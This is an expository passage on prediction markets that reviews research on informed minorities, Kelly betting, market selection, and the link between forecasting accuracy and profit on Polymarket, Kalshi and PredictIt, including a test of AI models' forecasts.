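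In their data, marginal traders were those who posted limit orders within 2 cents of the current price. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and it waits until somebody accepts it. A market order accepts the best offer available. Marginal traders forecast the outcome well and had invested more than other traders.

Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, objects that this does not explain why marginal traders have the power to set prices. A biased trader may be as confident as an unbiased one and can also post an order close to the price. If the unbiased traders have limited money, a large biased crowd can outbid them. Unbiased traders are also not always needed, since the biases of Republicans and Democrats may cancel out.

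Oliven and Rietz (2004), in *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made*, looked for mistakes that do not depend on who wins. On the Iowa exchange, traders could buy a full set of contracts, one on each possible outcome, for $1. Suppose a contract on Bill Clinton winning costs 60 cents, and someone is offering 43 cents for the contract on him losing. A trader can buy the set for $1 and sell the contract on him losing, which leaves them with the winning contract for 57 cents. Anyone who pays 60 has made a mistake, whatever they think of Clinton's chances. In the 1992 presidential market, people who accepted posted prices made such mistakes about 38% of the time, compared with about 5% for people who posted prices.

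The people who posted prices were much more careful than those who accepted them. But someone can be careful about arithmetic without knowing who will win an election, and neither finding answers Siemroth's question about power.

### How much money a correction takes

Suppose a crowd with total wealth W gives an event a 50% chance, but the true chance is 60%. The crowd consists of Kelly bettors, who stake more the further the price is from their belief. A second group, with total wealth V, knows the true chance. How large must V be to bring the price to 59%?

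If the informed bettors also follow Kelly, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth:

0.59 = (0.50W + 0.60V) / (W + V)

0.59W + 0.59V = 0.50W + 0.60V

0.09W = 0.01V

V = 9W

They need nine times as much money as the people they are correcting.

Now suppose the informed bettors stake everything they have. By the earlier formula for Kelly betting, the number of contracts that the crowd will sell at 59 cents is

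W × (0.59 − 0.50) / (0.59 × 0.41) ≈ 0.372W

The informed bettors have to buy all of these at 59 cents each, so

V = 0.59 × 0.372W ≈ 0.22W

The amount staked is the same in both cases. At a price of 59 cents, a Kelly bettor who believes the probability is 60% stakes (0.60 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4%, of their wealth, and 2.4% of 9W is 0.22W. Kelly bettors keep the other 97.6% in reserve. The bold bettors make an average profit of 1.7% but lose everything 40% of the time.

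| Price reached | Wealth needed if informed bettors follow Kelly | Wealth needed if they stake everything |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | W | 0.11W |
| 58% | 4W | 0.19W |
| 59% | 9W | 0.22W |
| 60% | no amount is enough | 0.25W |

Cautious bettors can make the first half of the correction with fairly little money, but they can't move the price the last percentage point. A fee of 2% of the stake would also remove the profit from buying at 59 cents, so even bold bettors would stop before the price reached that level.

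The amount the informed bettors need also depends on how the crowd behaves. If both groups stake everything on their beliefs, the informed bettors need 1.44W to reach 59%. But if the crowd consists of Kelly bettors who move their belief halfway towards the price, the amounts in the 59% row fall by half. A small minority can therefore correct a large crowd if the minority is rich or bets aggressively, or if the crowd bets cautiously or learns from the price.

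Informed bettors also have to want to trade. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and notes that a distortion can survive if few informed traders bet against it.

### Why people with more at stake may know more

Siemroth suggests a reason why traders with more money might also be better informed. In his model, traders start with an opinion about an event and can put effort into research before they bet. They are risk neutral, so they stake their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. Research produces a signal that points towards one outcome, and more effort makes the signal more reliable.

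Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader gives the event a 52% chance. Without research, they buy the contract and expect to make 4%. If research gives a signal that is right 70% of the time, they can bet on the outcome it indicates and expect to make 40%. The research is therefore worth 36% of their budget, which is $3.60 to someone with $10 and $360 to someone with $1,000. If the effort is equivalent to spending $50, only people with more than about $139 to bet will do the research.

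A trader who starts out believing the probability is 90% has no use for the research. If the signal points the other way, their estimate falls to 79% under Bayes' rule, still far above the price, so they would buy the contract anyway. Research is most valuable to people whose estimates are close to the price, because it could change which side they take.

Since people with larger budgets also buy more contracts, the best-informed traders tend to have the most influence on the price. This answers part of the objection to the marginal trader hypothesis, because informed traders don't need special power to set prices and can start out biased. They also don't need to learn from the price, though most models of informed trading make the strong assumption that they do. In one of Siemroth's numerical examples, letting traders do research brought the price about 10 percentage points closer to the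 outcome, on average, than in a model like Manski's, where beliefs are fixed.

The model's weak point is the link between initial opinions and wealth. If rich traders start out with worse opinions than everyone else, or are too sure of themselves to do research, their money makes the odds less accurate. Siemroth accepts that weighting opinions by wealth may not help in that case.

He also derives the prediction that forecasts are better in markets where each trader invests more. The evidence in earlier sections gives this little support. Le found that large trades in Kalshi's political markets were made at less accurate prices than small ones, and Decker found that windfall gains did not change accuracy in the short run. However, a windfall raises a trader's budget without immediately making them better informed, so Decker's result does not rule out that larger budgets improve accuracy over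 time by leading traders to do more research.

### Skilled accounts on Polymarket

Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026), in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, searched every Polymarket trade from 2023 to 2025 for the informed minority. The sample covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading, according to the Jerusalem Post.

With so many accounts, some will have excellent records by luck, so the researchers compared each account's results with 10,000 simulations in which it bet on the same events but took sides at random. An account counts as a skilled winner if its real results are too good to be explained by luck. According to crypto.news, 3.14% of accounts qualified, or about 54,000.

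This figure alone is not convincing. A person who makes 20 even-money bets by tossing a coin has about a 2% chance of winning at least 15. If 2% of unskilled accounts passed a test of skill by luck, a sample of this size would contain about 34,000 false successes.

The better evidence comes from testing the same accounts on separate data. Of the accounts classed as skilled in a first sample, 44% were classed as skilled again in a second. If the first result had been luck alone, only a few per cent should have qualified again. In a similar test of actively managed mutual funds, about 10% of those first classed as skilled kept that status.

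Profit was a poor guide to skill. Only 12% of the biggest winners did better than the random benchmark, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on an independent set of events. The researchers classed 67% of all accounts as unlucky or unskilled losers. Market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, were another 0.1%, according to LeCompte in *Wisdom of a Few?*. Market makers and skilled winners together took just over 30% of total profits, so most of the winnings went to people whose success the researchers could not distinguish from luck.

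The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome. Gómez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, writes that these accounts do most of the work of getting information into prices (price discovery) and react to news the moment it arrives. Other people do most of the trading but do not make prices more accurate. The study also found that prices were closer to the final outcome when skilled traders made up more of the market.

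That last finding may mean that skilled traders improve prices, or that they choose markets where decisive news has just appeared and the price is about to become accurate anyway. Their ability to predict outcomes is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers called them skilled for having picked the right side. But its persistence across samples shows that the definition doesn't fully explain it.

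The test can also miss someone with inside information who opens an account, makes one large bet and disappears, because the record is too short to test. The researchers therefore flagged 1,950 suspected insider accounts separately, using a rule of thumb about how each account behaved over its lifetime. Nobody knows how many of these had inside information, although US prosecutors have indicted a master sergeant in connection with bets on the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026. The suspected insiders moved prices faster than skilled traders did, but only in isolated markets, so they can hardly explain why prices are accurate across tens of thousands of events.

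### Posting prices and accepting them

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, also doubt that insider trading explains the largest winners on Polymarket, but they are more cautious about attributing the wins to skill. Traders' monthly performance persists only modestly in their data, and they warn that even this may reflect who remains in the sample. Losing traders often quit, so those who remain are not typical of those who started.

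In their sample of 588 million trades, successful traders post limit orders and unsuccessful ones use market orders, the same division that Oliven and Rietz saw in Iowa. InGame reports that contracts bought by the top 2% of traders were eventually worth 8 to 15 cents more than their purchase price, while those bought by the worst performers were worth about 15 cents less.

A market maker can profit from posting prices without special knowledge of the event. For example, if a contract pays $1 on an event with a 20% chance and the market maker sells it for 22 cents, each sale to a casual bettor earns 2 cents on average. A sale to someone who knows that the event will happen loses 78 cents, so the market maker breaks even if there are 39 casual buyers for every informed one.

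Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a subsidy of this kind in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Informed trading moved prices more in markets about a single person or company than in markets about broader subjects. Market makers set only a modestly wider gap between their buying and selling prices in these single-subject markets, though they should have needed a much wider one to protect themselves. They still earned twice as much per contract, because ordinary traders bet too heavily on "yes" in markets that mostly ended in "no", and those traders' losses more than covered what market makers lost to informed traders.

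The money that casual bettors lose through their mistakes therefore helps to correct prices, because it keeps market makers willing to trade with people who know more. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that a bigger crowd can make prices better or worse, since uninformed bettors distort them but also, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, make information worth collecting.

### Politics and profit on Kalshi

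Before the 2024 US presidential election, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a better chance than the main polling models did. Critics blamed the traders, many of whom were young men and presumably liked him. Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested this explanation in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, using anonymised records of Kalshi's election trading from 4 October, when it first listed such contracts, to election day.

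The critics were right about the traders' sex and age, as 86% were male and half were under 30. But most of the money came from Democratic areas. Trump had won only 28% of the two-party vote in the traders' home zip codes, weighted by dollars traded, so a market that reflected only local politics should have favoured Kamala Harris.

The markets also had better Brier scores than the polling models over the final month:

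| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 |

These scores are less decisive than they look. Kalshi gave Trump a 57% chance on average, and the models gave him 50% or 51%. A forecast of 57% scores about 0.185 if Trump wins and 0.325 if he loses, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored worse than all three models with the same prices. The battleground states add little independent evidence, because Trump won all seven.

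Other contests were closer. Across 19 Senate races, Kalshi scored 0.090, FiveThirtyEight 0.094 and The Economist 0.108. In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight beat Kalshi, 0.192 to 0.241. The House contracts were open for only six days and attracted just $236,000, which may have been too little to interest anyone with good information.

Crane and Strumpf's main evidence concerns the traders themselves. Sorting them by how often they traded reveals very different groups:

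| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of dollar volume | Presidential money on Trump | Return per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

People who traded once put 73% of their presidential money on Harris. They may have bet to show support for their candidate, or because the less likely winner offered a larger payout. Local politics cannot fully explain their choice, because one-trade users from Republican areas also mostly bet on Democrats. The very low returns of one-trade users as a group are weak evidence of poor judgement, since they would have been the most successful group if Harris had won.

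Crane and Strumpf used the vote in each trader's home zip code to estimate how much politics influenced each group. A trader from an area that voted 80% for Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. On this measure, Republicans with ten or fewer trades put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican outcomes than Democrats did. The gap was 4.5 points for traders with 11 to 100 trades and zero for those with more than 100.

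Mixed zip codes make the party differences look smaller than they are. In areas where one party won more than 75% of the vote, the party gap was 31 points for people who traded once and 37 points for those with 2 to 10 trades. It was still indistinguishable from zero for people with more than 100 trades.

Crane and Strumpf believe they are the first to directly confirm the marginal trader hypothesis in a large election market. In their view, casual traders bet according to their politics, but this bias does not affect the price because the traders who supply 93% of the volume do not bet that way. New York's election bettors in 1900 fit this account. They were all men, 44% were bankers or brokers, and the city's betting markets were well calibrated in that period.

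The Kalshi results show that trading volume came mainly from people whose positions did not follow local politics, but it is less clear whether those people set the price. Volume counts every purchase and sale, so someone who buys and sells the same contract all day adds a lot to it. Traders with more than 100 trades supplied only about 55% of the $169 million spent buying the two main presidential contracts. Casual traders may have had more influence on the price than their 7% of volume suggests.

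Most of the heavy traders' volume also came from people who held positions on both sides. These people were often market makers, whose holdings depend on what others want to buy and sell, so the lack of a partisan lean in their positions is weak evidence of what they believed.

Crane and Strumpf reply that these two-sided traders paid fair prices, because their purchases won 50.7% of the time at prices that implied 51.4%. But buying both sides makes this test very easy to pass. Someone who buys one Trump contract at 57 cents and one Harris contract at 43 cents pays an average of 50 cents, and exactly one of the two contracts will win, even if Trump's true chance is 90%.

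The other heavy traders, who mostly took one side, did show a partisan gap. It was 4.8 points on the first measure and 20 points in the strongly partisan areas, smaller than among casual traders but still substantial. Among all traders with more than 100 trades, the gap is 5.6 points if every trader counts equally. It disappears only when traders are weighted by their money, so the people without a partisan lean are a small part of an already small group.

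Other exchanges may also have determined Kalshi's prices. Polymarket, Betfair and the bookmakers were quoting odds on the same election, and Kalshi's prices stayed close to theirs. A trader with no opinion about the election could profit by buying Trump contracts on Kalshi whenever they were cheaper there than elsewhere. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that their data cannot show where the price originated. On Polymarket, one trader with several accounts had built a position of more than $30 million on Trump.

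### What a limit on stakes does

A cap on stakes should weaken an informed minority, because it prevents a few people from having much more influence than everyone else. Suppose 3% of Kelly bettors know that an event has a 60% chance and the rest believe 50%. If all the bettors have the same amount of money, the price is 50.3%. If the informed 3% hold half the money, the price is 55%.

PredictIt, a small American exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, its prices gave Trump an average 53% chance of winning. Both that figure and its Brier score were between those of the polling models and the uncapped markets. Crane and Strumpf also have PredictIt data from the 2016 election that include traders' registered party. Registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats.

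They consider this 22-point gap a sign that politics had more influence where the cap held back profit-seeking traders. The evidence fits the theory, but the comparison with Kalshi does not isolate the effect of the cap. Party registration identifies partisans far better than a zip code does, yet the PredictIt gap is smaller than the 31 to 37 points among Kalshi's casual traders in strongly partisan areas. The PredictIt sample also included only 178 Democrats and 61 Republicans, and it came from a different election. PredictIt's fees were high too, which would discourage people from correcting its prices even without a cap.

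Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, compared large and small stakes on Polymarket. They identified accounts that had backed only Trump or only Harris in September 2024, and selected those with purchases in the top 5% (at least $2,788) and the bottom 5% (at most $1.09). They then examined how each group divided its October trading among 21 subjects, excluding the market on who would win the presidency.

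Large backers of the two candidates spread their money similarly, with a divergence of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), compared with 0.28 for small backers. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues suggest that political bias becomes more costly as stakes grow, so large investors adopt similar strategies.

This agrees with Crane and Strumpf's finding that politics matters less among the most active traders, but it concerns what people bet on, not whether they were right. Two traders can both favour sports and cryptocurrency and lose money on each. The difference between 0.07 and 0.28 was not statistically significant in a test that reassigned accounts to the two candidates at random. Four of the study's six comparisons were significant in that test, but the two that weighted accounts by money, which is what matters for prices, were not.

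### Do the few have to be rational?

The marginal trader hypothesis seems to make rationality necessary after all, at least for a few people. But improving a price only requires betting on the right side of it. Return to the crowd with wealth W that believes 50% when the truth is 60%, and suppose the minority overreacts to its information and believes 65%. If everyone follows Kelly, the price depends on the minority's wealth:

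| Minority's wealth | Price | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10 points too low |
| W | 57.5% | 2.5 points too low |
| 2W | 60% | none |
| 9W | 63.5% | 3.5 points too high |

These bettors always misjudge the event, yet they make the price more accurate at every level of wealth in the table. While they have less than 2W, they also make money on average, since they pay less than 60 cents for contracts worth 60. Researchers who classified accounts by their results would call them skilled, just because they are less wrong than the crowd. They lose money on average only when they are rich enough to push the price above 60 cents.

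Some successful traders may not form a view of the event at all. The Jerusalem Post reports that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made $70,000 by putting $440,000 into bets against events he considered absurdly unlikely. More than 73% of prediction markets resolve as "no", but "no" usually has a higher price to begin with, so that figure alone doesn't make it a good bet. However, Bartlett and O'Hara's evidence suggests that people on Kalshi overpay for "yes". Someone who understood this mistake could profit by always betting "no", and might pass the test of random trade directions, without knowing anything about the particular events.

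Accurate beliefs also do not guarantee sensible stakes. The bettors who staked everything were reckless, unless they truly did not mind risk, because they would be ruined two times in five. But staking everything let them correct the price with about a fortieth of the wealth that the Kelly bettors needed.

Efficient odds therefore don't require bettors to be rational. If the crowd's errors cancel, nobody has to know better than the average. In Othman's simulation, for example, random traders produced fairly accurate prices because their beliefs were right on average. But if the crowd shares a bias, some bettors must be more accurate than the price and have enough money and nerve to bet against it.

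The Polymarket and Kalshi studies suggest that an informed minority exists and does much to make prices accurate, but neither study can show what would happen without it. If the skilled 3% left Polymarket tomorrow, prices would probably get worse at first. But the next best informed people could then make more money by betting against the errors, and some who now lose to the experts or do not bother to trade would find it profitable to replace them.

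## How wins and losses move money towards better forecasters

Correcting a price can take a lot of money, and informed bettors can earn some of it by betting. Economists call this movement of money to better forecasters market selection. If all bettors follow the Kelly criterion, we can work out how fast it happens and where it ends.

### One round of Kelly betting

The rule takes its name from John Kelly, who published it in 1956. It avoids the ruin that comes from staking everything and, unlike staking the same small sum every time, lets winnings compound. A Kelly bettor who believes that an event has a chance b, and can buy contracts on it at a lower price p, stakes this share of their wealth:

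(b − p) / (1 − p)

If b is below p, they stake (p − b)/p of their wealth against the event.

A dollar staked on the event makes a profit of (1 − p)/p if the event happens. The bet therefore multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + [(b − p)/(1 − p)] × [(1 − p)/p] = b/p if the event happens

1 − (b − p)/(1 − p) = (1 − b)/(1 − p) if it does not

People who bet against the event have the same two multipliers. For every bettor, the multiplier is the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability implied by the price.

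Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) point out in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that Kelly bettors' shares of the money change according to Bayes' rule. The rule updates the probability that a hypothesis is right by multiplying it by the chance the hypothesis gave to what happened, then dividing by the average chance across all the hypotheses. Here each bettor is a hypothesis, and their share of the money is its probability. The average is the price, because Kelly bettors produce a price equal to their wealth-weighted mean belief.

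Suppose two bettors have $100 each and believe that an event has a 70% and a 50% chance. The price is 60 cents. The optimist stakes $25 on the event and the other bettor stakes $16.67 against it, which buys each of them about 41.7 contracts. If they keep the same beliefs about the next event of this kind, the result is:

| | Optimist's share of the money | Other bettor's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
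| Before the event | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| If it happens | 58.3% | 41.7% | 61.7% |
| If it does not | 37.5% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

A statistician who initially thought the two beliefs equally likely to be right would calculate exactly the same percentages.

### Why no bettor has to learn

Neither bettor changed their mind in this example, but the price still moved in response to the evidence. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated the process with 100 equally rich Kelly bettors, whose fixed beliefs were spread at random between 0% and 100%. They bet 150 times on an event with a 50% chance, and the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened.

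After 15 rounds, for example, the event had happened ten times, and the richest bettors were those who believed its chance was about two-thirds. A person who started with no idea of the chance and used Bayes' rule would estimate it at (10 + 1)/(15 + 2), or 65%, and the price was about the same. The order of the ten successes and five failures made no difference. Bettors who cannot learn can therefore produce a price that changes as a rational person's belief would, as long as some of them happen to hold roughly the right belief.

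*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the same connection to evaluate competing forecasts, by treating each forecaster as a Kelly bettor.

### A limit on how badly the price can do

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the price's logarithmic loss. This is another way of scoring forecasts, in which a forecast that gave probability q to what happened scores −ln(q), and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Adding up the scores over any series of events gives

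price's total loss ≤ bettor's total loss + ln(1/w)

where w is the share of the money that the bettor had at the start. This is true of every bettor, including the best one.

The proof takes only a few steps. Multiplying together all the ratios from the previous section's rounds of betting shows that a bettor who starts with a share w ends with

w × e^(price's total loss − bettor's total loss)

Nobody can have more than all the money, so this share is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives the guarantee.

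If the best forecaster starts with 1% of the money, the constant is ln(100), or about 4.6, which equals the loss from giving a 1% chance to one event that then happens. Over 1,000 events, this is less than 0.005 per event, about the same as the average extra loss from forecasting 55% when the true chance is 60%. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to make the forecasters do badly.

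However, the comparison is with the best bettor, who may not be very good. If everyone overestimates the chance of an event by at least ten percentage points, the price will be too high by at least that much, however long they bet. The proof also assumes that everyone bets according to the Kelly criterion, that there is no margin, and that money never enters or leaves the market.

### When the best bettor wins everything

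Selection can make good odds worse. In the earlier race, two Kelly bettors with beliefs of 40% and 80% produced an implied probability of 60%, which was correct. Both beliefs were wrong by 20 points, but the pessimist's average logarithmic loss is 0.754 per race and the optimist's is 0.778, because the optimist's loss is large when the horse fails to win. If they keep betting on identical races, the pessimist will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money, and the implied probability will move from 60% to 40%, though this could take thousands of races.

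*Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens if bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. In one simulation, two bettors bet repeatedly on an event with a 60% chance of happening. One believed the chance was 30% and the other believed it was 80%. At full Kelly stakes, the bettor who believed 80% won all the money and the price moved to 80%. At 1% of the Kelly stake, both stayed in the market and the price averaged about 60%.

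Suppose both bettors stake half the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as staking the full amount on a belief halfway between one's own and the price. If the 80% bettor has nearly all the money, the price is close to 80%, so the 30% bettor bets as if the probability were about 55%. That is much closer to the truth than 80%, so the poorer bettor's share tends to grow. If the 30% bettor has nearly all the money, the 80% bettor also bets as if the probability were about 55% and recovers in the same way. In this example, both survive unless they stake more than about 85% of the Kelly amount.

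The two surviving bettors can together be more accurate than the better of them only if the true probability lies between their beliefs. Kets and colleagues prove that if both beliefs are too high, the bettor closer to the truth takes all the money, whatever fraction of their wealth the bettors stake. So when all bettors err in the same direction, the movement of money between them reduces the bias only to that of the least biased bettor.

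Even when the truth lies between the two beliefs, Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, find that the price is less accurate than Kets and colleagues suggested. The price keeps fluctuating between the beliefs, and its average approaches the truth only as the stakes shrink towards zero. The error is much larger at more realistic stakes, such as half or a quarter of the Kelly amount. Staking 1% of the Kelly amount implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion between about 75 and 120, whereas in an experiment that Bottazzi and Giachini cite, no more than 6% of people had a coefficient above 1.37.

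They also give an example in which the average price is further from the truth than one of the bettors. The true chance is 20%, the bettors believe it is 10% and 32%, and they stake 96% of the Kelly amount. The price averages 31.9%, about 12 points too high, while the pessimist's belief is 10 points too low. But the average price always has a lower expected logarithmic loss than both bettors if both survive. The pessimist does badly on this measure because it heavily penalises giving too low a chance to something that happens.

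Small stakes have a drawback if the market already contains an accurate bettor. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100 bettors staking a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating instead of settling near 50%. It behaved roughly like an average of past results in which each result lost 4% of its weight every round, and so half its weight after 17 rounds.

### Why a little learning can be worse than none

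Learning from the price can do more harm than staking too little. Bottazzi and Giachini consider two bettors, one of whom always adopts the last price as their new belief. The price then moves steadily towards the other bettor's belief, even if the imitator started out knowing the truth. In their simulations, an outsider with too little money to affect the price could have made a profit by copying the price. But when the imitator's own bets help set the price, the imitator's original information is lost.

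Giachini and colleagues instead simulated learning from past results. Prices were most accurate when bettors used either none of the past results or all of them. Each bettor has two estimates of an event's chance, one too high and one too low. A bettor with no memory believes the midpoint. The others start from the midpoint, then use Bayes' rule to reweight the two estimates based on the last n results. Bettors with unlimited memory settle on whichever estimate is closer to the truth.

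The markets contained 50, 100 or 150 Kelly bettors. When the true chance was 50%, accuracy fell as the number of past results bettors remembered rose from zero, was lowest at about ten results, and then recovered. Accuracy did not differ significantly between markets where bettors remembered nothing and markets where they remembered everything.

A bettor with estimates of 30% and 70% illustrates the problem:

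| What the bettor remembers | Belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One result, in which the event happened | 58% |
| Ten results, in which it happened six times | 64% |
| Ten results, in which it happened seven times | 69% |

If the true chance is 50%, the event will happen at least seven times or at most three times in about a third of all runs of ten. In those runs, luck alone puts the bettor almost 20 points off. With a much longer memory, luck evens out and most bettors consistently prefer their better estimate.

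Selection cannot remove this error, because everyone has seen the same ten results and errs in the same direction at the same time. It can only favour bettors who are hard to mislead. A bettor with a short memory needs two estimates close to the truth to be right in every round, whereas one with no memory needs only an accurate midpoint and one with unlimited memory needs only one good estimate. Bettors of these last two kinds are easier to find in a crowd of 100, and they end up with most of the money.

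The U-shape flattens out in very large crowds, which are likely to include someone with two good estimates. It broke down when the true chance was 95%, because any estimate above the truth then had to be nearly right, which helped the bettors who learned most. The simulation also assumes that the chance never changes. When it does change, such as when a football team loses its best player, ignoring recent results is a much worse strategy.

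### How many bets selection takes

In practice, selection may be too slow to matter. Suppose one Kelly bettor knows that each event in a series has a 60% chance, while another believes a lower figure b. Bottazzi and Giachini's formula for the average change in the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth gives, for each bet,

0.6 × ln(0.6/b) + 0.4 × ln[0.4/(1 − b)]

If they start with equal wealth and the events are independent, this implies approximately:

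| Worse bettor's belief | Bets before the better one typically has 90% of the money | Bets before the better one has a 98% chance of being richer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 390 |
| 55% | 430 | 1,550 |
| 58% | 2,660 | 9,600 |
| 59% | 10,600 | 38,500 |

Halving the gap between the beliefs roughly quadruples the number of bets needed. At one bet a week, 430 bets take more than eight years. An informed minority also starts with less than half of the money. A bettor who knows the true probability but has only 1% of the money would typically need about 900 bets to match the wealth of a crowd that puts the probability at 55%.

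Money moves slowly between bettors whose forecasts are close, but this does little damage because a price between 58% and 60% is never wrong by more than two points. Large errors cost bettors more and disappear faster. But even 110 bets is far more than the number of presidential elections in a lifetime, so a bettor can get rich from elections only by betting on many contests or by trading often as the price changes.

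### New money and capped stakes

New money can also enter real markets. In the example with two bettors, suppose the event happens, the loser tops up their account to $100 from their wages, and the winner spends the profit. The next price is 60% again, so the result of the first bet has no effect on it.

*Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg investigation by Silverman, Popper and Patino (2026), counted two million Polymarket accounts active since the start of 2025. Almost half had made or lost less than $10, as one would expect in a market with many newcomers. More than 100,000 had lost at least $1,000, nearly twice as many as had made that much. If newcomers keep arriving with the same misconceptions, a mistake can persist even though it ruins the people who make it. This may be one reason why traders on Kalshi still bet too heavily on "yes",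 as Bartlett and O'Hara found.

New money also helps keep informed bettors in the market. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, argues that markets work badly when casual bettors lose too little to cover the informed bettors' costs. If selection removed every weaker forecaster, the best ones would have nobody left to win from, which would bring back the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox.

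Limits on stakes weaken selection more directly. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that PredictIt's limit was $3,500 per contract by 2025, so a trader who had turned $3,500 into $350,000 could still stake only $3,500 on one. It also notes that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict limits, including the Iowa Electronic Markets. Money moving to better forecasters is unlikely to explain most of the accuracy on those exchanges.

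On Polymarket, which allows much larger bets, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues calculate that the top 1% of accounts hold 79.2% of the money staked. Selection could produce this concentration, but so could a few rich people opening accounts. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues warn that people who risk more money do not necessarily have better information.

### Good forecasts that lose money

In the model, a Kelly bettor's logarithmic loss relative to the price determines their wealth exactly. Accuracy and wealth are much less closely related under other staking rules and other measures of accuracy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that inaccurate forecasters can make money and accurate ones can lose it.

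In one example, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents. The true chance of the event is 60%, but a forecaster believes it is 90%. The forecaster's estimate is off by 30 percentage points and the price by only 10, but the forecaster still makes 20% on average by buying the contract, because the estimate and the true chance are both above the price.

The size of the stake still matters. A Kelly bettor who believed the chance of winning was 90% would stake 80% of their wealth, and over a long series of bets their money would shrink by about a quarter per bet. Someone equally overconfident who made small, equal bets would survive.

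Gu and colleagues recommend stakes that depend on how accuracy is scored. For the Brier score, the number of contracts should be proportional to the gap between the forecast and the price. If T is the true chance and a bettor buys 2(b − p) contracts, the expected profit before trading costs is

2(b − p)(T − p) = [(p − T)² − (b − T)²] + (b − p)²

The term in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy over the price, and the last term measures how much the forecaster disagrees with the price. In the example, the bracketed term is −0.08 and the last term is 0.16, so the forecaster makes eight cents. Under this rule, a forecaster with a positive advantage always has a positive expected profit if trading costs are small enough.

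Kelly betting does not have the same guarantee when accuracy is measured by the Brier score. Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 10%, 10% and 80%, and prices of 80, 10 and 10 cents. A forecast of 64%, 32% and 4% has a better expected Brier score than the prices, but a Kelly bettor who relied on it would lose 28% of their money on average. This is consistent with Beygelzimer and colleagues' guarantee, which is for logarithmic loss. By that measure the forecast is worse than the prices, because it gives the most likely outcome only a 4% chance, while the prices give it 10%.

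Gu and colleagues tested several staking rules on 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI models made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket, assuming that the bets would not move prices. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more accurate than the market, would have earned 39% with stakes proportional to its disagreement with the price, but would have lost almost everything with Kelly stakes. A version of GPT-5.5 had a worse average Brier score than the market but would still have made 17% with proportional stakes. Gu and colleagues attribute the poor results of Kelly staking to its sensitivity to badly calibrated probabilities.

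They also ran a small live trial on Kalshi, which turned $200 into $361 in 26 days. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%, so the trial is weak evidence about long-run profits.

Human traders show a similar gap between being right and making money. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a 2026 study by the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova, who analysed 222 million trades on Polymarket. Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money. Automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time but made $133 million.

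The share of winning picks is a poor measure of forecasting skill because it ignores the price. Someone who buys at 85 cents must be right 85% of the time to break even, while someone who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes 10%. Della Vedova found that no type of trader picked winners more often than the prices they paid implied. Bots earned more because they got better prices. On average, they entered more than eight days before a contract settled, compared with about three days for casual traders, and this timing accounted for roughly 70% of their advantage. Much of the rest came from posting limit orders instead of accepting other people's prices.

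Della Vedova concludes that execution, the ability to trade at a good price, matters more than information. But the two are hard to separate. A trader who buys at 50 cents before the price rises to 85 may have been quick, or may have understood the event better than other people did.

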